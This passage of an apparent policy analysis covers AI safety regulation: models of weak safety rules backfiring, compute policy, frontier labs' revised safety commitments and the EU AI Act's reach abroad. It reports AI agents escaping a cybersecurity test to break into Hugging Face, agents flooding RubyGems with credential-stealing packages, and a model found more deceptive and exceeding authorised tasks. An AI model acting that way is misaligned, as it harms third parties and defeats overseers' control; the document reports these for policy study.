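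The exact condition for backfiring has two parts. The floor f must be lower than the safety level that the firms would have reached without it, which is what the researchers mean by a weak rule. The developer must also earn more by doing the least it can:

k × v × f − c0 × m² > the developer's profit without the rule

In this condition, m is the lowest base safety that keeps the specialist from pulling out. It equals f − √((1 − k) × v × f / c1), or zero if that is negative. With the numbers in the table, a floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces overall safety, a lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety.

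Laufer and colleagues proved that for every division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak floor backfires. The range of floors that backfire widens as the developer's share grows. If the developer gets a fifth of the revenue instead of half, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire.

### When a rule helps both firms

The last row of the table is the more hopeful result. With a safety floor for each firm, final safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. They would like to make this deal themselves, but the specialist would break it. Once the developer had built a base model with a safety level of 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, and 0.250 by adding the promised 0.50. The developer would earn 0.125, less than if it had never agreed. It can foresee this, so it doesn't do the extra work unless a rule binds both firms and makes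 their promises credible.

If the regulator sets the base model's floor a small amount e above its unregulated level, and the final product's floor 2e above its unregulated level, the developer gains k × v × e − c0 × e² and the specialist gains (1 − k) × v × e − c1 × e². Both are better off if e is less than both kv/c0 and (1 − k)v/c1. In the example, both of these limits are 0.50, and both firms gain most when e is 0.25, which gives the floors in the last row.

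The researchers then extended the model so that firms also choose how much to invest in performance. Safety work may make performance more expensive to improve, or may help it. A weak floor on the specialist can still backfire if both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. Some pair of slightly higher floors benefits both firms under similar conditions, but the proof doesn't cover cases where safety and performance strongly help each other.

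Weak rules could still backfire when the firms bargained over the revenue. The researchers simulated 49,686 games in which the firms heard the rule and then chose how to divide the revenue, using three standard ways of reaching a deal. Some weak rules backfired under all three.

The proofs assume quadratic costs and cover only one developer and one specialist. The researchers leave open what would happen if several firms competed at either stage. In the economic model, the specialist can only add safety, but in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Laufer also writes that the economic model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, liability or taxes would work best.

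For a weak rule to backfire, firms must also have been doing some safety work voluntarily. In the model, they do it because customers pay for it. Customers have much less reason to pay for preventing harm to other people, so a weak rule may have little voluntary work to displace. The model therefore fits a chatbot that gives patients bad advice better than one that helps someone make biological weapons.

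### An unregulated model inside a regulated product

Cursor's programming model, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, has the same structure. If Moonshot were U and Anysphere were a regulated company, the regulator could set a floor for the final product but would have no power over the base model, so it couldn't use either of the rules in the table that bind the developer.

A weak product rule would give U an incentive to cut its safety work. A strict rule would raise safety, but at the expense of the regulated company, the specialist. When the product has to reach a safety level of 0.60, U's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.297 and the specialist's falls to zero. If the required level were above 2, neither firm could make a profit and there would be no product.

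Three features of the real market make a difference here.

First, U may have little safety work to withdraw. A developer that gives away its model's weights often gets only a small share of the revenue from products built on them. If U's share were a tenth, its base model would start with a safety level of 0.05, and the worst possible floor would lower final safety from 0.50 to 0.475.

The specialist may also be able to choose another base model. Under the 0.40 floor, it earns 0.04 by building on U's stripped-down model. It could earn 0.188 by building on one that R had already brought to 0.25, if R asked for the same share of revenue. This gives the specialist a good reason to switch, and the risk of losing its business gives U a reason to keep working on safety. Making the bank liable for the agents it hires works the same way, and both depend on a safer supplier being available.

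The third difference is less encouraging, because the model assumes that a specialist can make up for any missing safety work if it spends enough. Laufer points out that a company adapting a base model can't easily find the weaknesses it inherits. A medical software company can check summaries of patients' notes against the originals, but it would struggle to discover tampering with the base model's training data. A product rule therefore can't reliably replace safety work that only U can do.

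### Does competition prevent backfiring?

In Tsoy's model of one supplier and several competing product firms, by contrast, a weak minimum safety standard for the product firms has no effect, and a stricter one never reduces safety work.

The reason is that product firms adjust their safety work to what the supplier has already done. Each firm loses money when its AI causes an accident, so it has a target level of safety, which rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of safety work. If the target is 100 and the supplier has provided the equivalent of 60, each product firm adds 40. If the supplier has provided 120, each adds nothing. A rule that requires 80 has no effect, because the firms would reach 100 anyway. A rule that requires 130 makes them do more, and may lead the supplier to do more as well.

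In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however safe the base model is, until a rule forces it to make up a shortfall. The rule therefore gives the developer a new opportunity to free-ride. In Tsoy's model, product firms make up the shortfall even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the supplier no new opportunity to free-ride. Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

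Evidence on how product firms test could help decide which model is more realistic. If firms usually test less when they build on a safer base model, Tsoy's assumption is closer to the truth. If they run the same tests whatever they build on, weak product rules are more worrying.

In Tsoy's model, competition leads firms to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Across the industry, the rivals' losses partly offset that firm's gain. Fiercer competition can also reduce safety work, because it lowers profits and a firm that sells less has less to gain from preventing accidents. Total safety work can fall when a few more firms enter the market, or when fairly distinct products become somewhat more alike. It can rise again when there are many firms, because the supplier's work then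 benefits more customers who can pay for it.

The supplier also does more safety work when it charges product firms a flat subscription than when it charges for each token. A per-token fee makes every use more expensive, so the firms use the model less and the supplier earns less from making it safer.

Tsoy's rules cover every product firm equally, so the model can't show what happens when rules bind only some of them. It does suggest that a strict rule on R's product might have the opposite effect to leakage. If the rule led the supplier to improve the base model that both products use, U's product would become safer too. However, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement and equal costs across product firms. The result is reassuring about everyday faults that cost the seller money, but it is of little use for judging a firm whose mistakes harm other people.

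### What if a rule makes computing power more expensive?

Governments can change the price of computing power by taxing it, subsidising it or restricting chip sales, and some of these measures affect only certain developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how such price changes affect safety when developers are racing for a prize.

Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

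- Performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β
- Safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve as the developer spends more on them, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody wins and every developer is harmed.

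When the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold is 1, and cheaper chips lead a developer to double its spending on both safety and performance. Its safety score then falls by 29% if θ is 2, because the more capable system is so much harder to control, but rises by 19% if θ is 0.5. The score is the odds of not causing a disaster, so a 29% fall would lower a developer's chance of not causing one from 90% to about 86%. Nobody knows the value of θ for today's most capable systems, so it is hard to tell whether expensive chips make the world safer or more dangerous.

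In the main version, any developer can cause the disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of each developer's chance of not causing it. If R has a 90% chance of causing no disaster and U has an 85% chance, the overall chance of avoiding one is 76.5%. A rule that raises R's figure to 96% lifts the overall chance to 81.6%. R's safety work helps more here than under a pure weakest-link risk, but it cannot lift the overall chance above U's 85%. The gain disappears if U responds by cutting corners until its own figure drops just below 80%.

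Jensen and colleagues' results on helping a single developer are the most relevant to unequal rules. They found that a small subsidy could reduce safety, because the developer that receives it may use most of the advantage to improve performance. A very large subsidy made disaster extremely unlikely, because the other developers could no longer compete and the favoured one could stop racing and spend heavily on safety.

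This matters for governments that want to help R with cheap computing power, or to hold U back by restricting its chips. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, since the rivals may take less care to keep up. A modest advantage for R could therefore reduce safety, even though an overwhelming one would improve it.

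The result about very large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. If a developer would also profit from reaching a powerful system sooner, it might keep rushing even after its rivals had given up. Jensen and colleagues found their results by solving many versions of the game by computer, so they are patterns across the cases tested, not mathematical proofs. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race. The model also has no minimum safety standard, so it is a better guide to chip policy than to a testing rule.

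### How AI differs from pollution and privacy

Economists worried about leakage long before AI, especially in climate policy. If one country charges steelmakers for their emissions, buyers may turn to steel from a country that doesn't. The break-even formula fits this case well, with emissions per tonne of steel in place of risk per unit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. A border charge on imported steel can reduce the incentive to switch.

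Leakage could be much faster in AI than in steel, because AI customers can move more easily than steel production can. A new steel plant takes years to build, and steel is expensive to ship. But a software developer using a marketplace such as OpenRouter can replace R's model with U's by changing a setting.

But an AI developer may have less incentive to leave than a steelmaker does. Much of the cost of AI safety is fixed, while an emissions charge applies to every tonne of steel. A steelmaker can also escape a local pollution limit by moving its factory abroad, but R can't escape an AI rule by moving its offices if the rule depends on where the customer is. Only a supplier beyond the reach of enforcement would then have an advantage.

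Abiri's evidence that environmental rules encourage innovation doesn't show how much leakage to expect. A rule could lead the firms that stay to invent cleaner methods while some of their customers still switch to firms the rule doesn't cover.

Privacy law is a closer comparison because it also governs digital services. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Although the law binds foreign firms too, it could still shift customers toward large firms. Small firms find fixed compliance costs harder to bear, and a cautious business may prefer a large supplier with a big legal department.

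Customers would then move from small suppliers to large ones. If the large suppliers are also more careful, total risk falls, but competition weakens. AI laws that exempt small developers push customers toward small suppliers instead. A small developer below New York's revenue threshold, for example, avoids costs that a large one must pay. Whether that increases risk depends on what the small developer sells. A company that makes a narrow tool for sorting invoices may be less dangerous than R even if it never writes a safety framework.

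Neither comparison gives a leakage rate that a regulator could apply directly to AI. To use the break-even formula, the regulator would need to know how many customers left because of the rule, where they went and how risky their use was after they moved.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 offers a rough check on how many customers leave. Anthropic lost about 15% of its share of OpenRouter's traffic in the two weeks after the order, and Z.ai's new model probably accounts for some of that loss. In the original example, R would have to lose 55% of its sales before the rule reduced overall safety, although a longer or broader suspension could have caused a loss closer to 55%.

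Customers can move in large enough numbers for other reasons, as they did when Chinese models spread on OpenRouter. Such a shift weakens the effect of R's rule even if the rule didn't cause it. If U already had 60 of the 100 units when the rule took effect, making R safer would cut total risk by 24, half as much as when R had 80 units.

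## How have regulated developers changed their safety commitments?

Competition from less careful developers can also change what regulated developers are willing to promise. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have voluntary safety policies for their most capable models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, each made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Laws such as California's require large developers to publish a safety framework, but each developer writes its own, so it can usually weaken a promise without breaking the law.

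### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

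Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes the old policy as committing the company to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the change, because a footnote in the October 2024 version already made an exception for cases where a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

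Anthropic attributes its policy change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but nobody has enough reason to act alone. It writes that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could contribute less to safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do, so the change isn't evidence that careless rivals had already taken its customers or its lead.

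Competition was only one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It thought that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example was a security standard designed to stop the world's most capable hacking organisations. The think tank RAND, which wrote the standard, says that meeting it is "currently not possible". Even a developer with no competitors would have struggled to keep a promise to meet it. By contrast, Anthropic found that the safeguards it had already introduced against chemical and biological weapons were affordable.

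### Company plans and industry recommendations

The new policy lists the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors and, separately, the steps Anthropic thinks all leading developers should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to taking the second set of steps alone.

Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry on models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, since it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. The two differ on models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of such a model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get around the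 safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model.

Developers outside the rules make these recommendations more expensive to follow. Anthropic writes that security should be strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Under that standard, a developer inside the regime would have to protect its model weights from developers outside it, but not from others that follow the same rules.

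Anthropic partly replaced its promise to pause with duties to publish. It sets safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and it issues a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but go ahead partly because competitors' systems would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic therefore has to disclose when it relies on this argument, but no regulator can reject the argument.

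### When would Anthropic still delay a model?

Anthropic kept three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a major cause.

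| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
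| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

One careless competitor can release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay. Suppose Anthropic and U are both about to develop highly capable models, and U has poor safeguards. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because U can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic's obligation to delay then depends on the least careful developer, much as a weakest-link risk does. If U were a year behind, whether Anthropic had to delay would depend on what counts as "soon", which Anthropic doesn't define.

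These conditions may soon be met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it wasn't certain.

When none of the three commitments applies, Anthropic's managers decide whether to pause. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

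### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI had made room for a similar response ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to meet four conditions:

- Confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
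- Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- Assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The condition on overall risk is much stricter for some dangers than for others. Weaker safeguards against fraud would add to the total harm, so the condition should rule out weakening them by much. For a weakest-link risk such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI could argue that once a rival had released an equally capable model with no safeguards, relaxing its safeguards would add almost nothing to the danger. OpenAI would still have to stay more protective than the rival, but that would be easy if the rival were careless enough.

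It is unclear whether the clause is still in effect. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause and doesn't appear to have done so. The changes it announced in 2026 made its requirements stricter.

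Google DeepMind included a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The three companies' clauses cover less careful competitors in general. Anthropic's main competitors include OpenAI and Google, which are subject to the same Californian law. A regulated developer that does only the legal minimum can still be the careless rival these clauses describe. The clauses are therefore good evidence that leading developers want to be free to respond to such rivals, but only partial evidence about developers like U.

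### Do these clauses encourage a race?

Defenders of Anthropic argue that a careful company does more good by staying in the race than by leaving it. RogerDearnaley made this case on the forum LessWrong, in a comment on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If rapid AI development had an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic does it and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic, even if it thinks that everyone should slow down.

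The argument also depends on how much Anthropic's presence speeds up other developers, which nobody has measured. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if the extra competition makes every developer hurry and lowers each one's chance of success by more than 7 percentage points, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race.

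The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race towards better safety, and that this draws others into both races. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

Mowshowitz has also criticised the policy change as a breach of trust, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection holds even if the new policy is more sensible than the old one. Developers need to believe one another's promises if they are to agree to restrain themselves together, and Anthropic dropped this one before the situation it feared had arisen.

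In November, just before Anthropic's stock market launch, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, and its chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, also criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute called this race "reckless" in the headline of its statement.

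In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a successful company can raise standards across the industry. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He concedes that this method works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

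There is some evidence that developers follow each other's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). But these companies recruit from the same small group of researchers and care about the same audience. A developer outside the rules may not be competing for any of those people, in which case Anthropic's example would put much less pressure on it.

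### Did developers become less careful in practice?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions later in 2026 suggest that competition hadn't stopped them from making costly safety decisions. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both that incident and early signs that Astra might reach the critical threshold for cyber capability.

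OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

On the same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. By November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements had slowed its releases. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out that month, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

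OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the pause in training followed an embarrassing security failure. These decisions are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a danger fell almost entirely on outsiders and a competitor was ignoring it.

Anthropic held back new models nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and CEO Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training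 a model that advances the frontier and using it to help develop more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

Six weeks is a substantial delay by Amodei's estimates. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese developers.

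Some readers doubted that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't easily tell without seeing Anthropic's training schedule.

The delay shows that a company can drop a promise to pause and still slow down, but a voluntary delay gives competitors less to rely on than a promise would. OpenAI would take a risk by slowing down in response, since Anthropic could resume training at any time.

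### A proposal for shared limits

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would change as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

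OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, while shared rules would let each developer know what the others must do. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't decided where to set the threshold or what passing would require.

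Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model had reached a limit.

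Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. He published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer close to the limit could use it to improve its model at difficult work without making the model much better at predicting text.

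Even a perfect measure would leave U free to ignore the limit. If U published its model's weights, the participating developers could calculate the model's perplexity, so they would at least know when U had overtaken them. They would then have to choose between holding back and following U, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore calls for government measures that change developers' incentives, as well as collective action by developers.

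### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic's plans to sell shares required it to describe its competitive position to potential investors. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus in October in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its progress only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI.

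Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. The delay Anthropic announced a month later suggests that he was right or that the company had changed its mind. His account concerns rivals in general, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic blamed developers outside the rules for lost business.

Shareholders have limited power to make Anthropic take more risks. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Its founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Investors also didn't seem to mind the November delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that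 the shares rose on the news, although a single day's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about safety.

### Delayed releases and lobbying

Developers can also respond to a rule by not releasing a product where the rule applies. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Meta's complaint was about European regulators, not less regulated competitors. Such a decision leaves European customers with fewer regulated suppliers.

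In March 2025, OpenAI made the argument about unregulated competitors more directly in its submission on the US government's AI Action Plan. It warned that China could benefit from regulatory arbitrage if American states passed their own AI laws, and asked for federal protection from those laws.

By late 2026, the leading developers were asking for more binding rules. Amodei wants a regulator, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China down with measures such as chip export controls.

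Anthropic would gain commercially from a law like this, because its American competitors would have to run tests that it already runs voluntarily. Developers abroad would face the same requirement only if the law covered what they sold to American customers and somebody could enforce it.

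## How far can one jurisdiction's law reach a foreign developer?

A law can cover a developer anywhere in the world if the duties it imposes depend on where the customers are. Enforcing it is harder, because courts in one country generally don't collect another government's fines. A regulator therefore needs some way to put pressure on the developer, such as through its local bank account, its customers or a company it depends on.

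### How the EU AI Act covers developers abroad

The AI Act combines several legal techniques. The article numbers below come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act as amended in July.

| Technique | Articles | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by sale | 2(1)(a) | The act covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based |
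| Duties triggered by use | 2(1)(c) | The act covers foreign providers and business users of an AI system if its output is used in the EU |
| Local representative | 54 (models), 22 (high-risk systems) | A developer from outside the EU must appoint someone inside it to keep its documents and deal with the authorities |
| Duties on other firms | 23 to 26 | Importers, distributors and business users of high-risk systems have duties of their own |
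| Fines | 101 (models), 99 (systems) | The maximum depends on worldwide turnover |
| Withdrawal | 93 (models), 79 (systems) | Authorities can require a developer to take a product off the market |

Under the EU AI Act, giving a model away can count as placing it on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, lists API access, public repositories, cloud services and app stores among the ways to place a model on the market. A developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the provider, the act's term for the firm responsible, so it can't escape the act by leaving distribution to others.

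U can shift some of the responsibility through its licence, though. Suppose U supplies a model to a company outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If the company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the company becomes the model's provider. The Commission may find the company easier to reach than U, but the company may know little about how U trained the model.

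Before selling a foreign high-risk system, an importer must check that it has passed the required assessment and that its developer has a representative. But these duties start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and they don't cover a model sold on its own. A bank that hires U's agent directly over the internet may also have no importer to make these checks.

That agent is probably not high-risk if it only extracts figures from company filings, but it is high-risk if it scores people applying for loans. The bank will then have to assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep any logs under the bank's control for at least six months, and stop using the agent if it appears dangerous. Article 26 does not require a private bank to check that the agent passed its assessment.

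Article 25(4) may put more pressure on U. A company that builds a high-risk system on U's model must have a written agreement with U about the information and technical access it needs to comply. Most free open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this requirement.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also ask a developer under Article 93 to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and Article 101 allows a fine if the developer ignores the request.

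Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a model provider at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table applies this limit and two of the limits for AI systems to developers of different sizes.

| Violation | Legal maximum | Turnover of €200 million | Turnover of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €600 million |
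| Using AI for a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €1.4 billion |
| Misleading the authorities about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €200 million |

Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts for violations involving AI systems, but Article 101 does not extend this reduction to models. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. If such a developer refuses an inspection, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for the larger developer in the table.

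The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

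All of this works best when the company responds to regulators. A representative gives the AI Office an address in the EU, but Article 101 allows fines only against the model's provider. If the representative believes that U is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the office why, and the office then has no contact for U in the EU.

### Open-source models

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights, must not charge for the model, and must let anyone use, change and share it. Freshfields notes that a licence with restrictions based on the number of users doesn't qualify, so Moonshot's special condition for very large products might disqualify Kimi K2.5.

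A model with "systemic risk" gets no exemption. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights.

DeepSeek V3 shows how much a capable model can stay below that number. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A common approximation counts six operations per active parameter per token:

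6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, but it has to make that case itself. Until it does, a foreign developer with a qualifying licence needs no representative in the EU, even though the Commission would find developers with no European office the hardest to contact. DeepSeek also released V3 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to meet whatever duties apply.

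Open-source agents get a broader exemption. Under Article 2(12), the act applies to an open-source AI system only if the system is high-risk, falls under the rules on prohibited practices, or is subject to a transparency duty, such as telling people they are talking to an AI.

### Models used only in-house

A developer could use its most powerful model only internally and sell what the model helps it build. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market from the Act's scope, and Article 2(6) excludes models made solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* nevertheless counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

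*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for and against applying the Act to in-house models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume they are exempt. The Commission's reading isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face raised this problem in practice. An internal model never meant for release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, also took part. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. OpenAI might not have had to report anything if Sol had not been involved.

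The act's definition of a serious incident is another weak point. It covers death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, and "property" in it appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but these guidelines aren't binding either.

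In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the RubyGems software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident. So even when a developer has a large European business, reporting depends partly on its goodwill.

### Three American state laws

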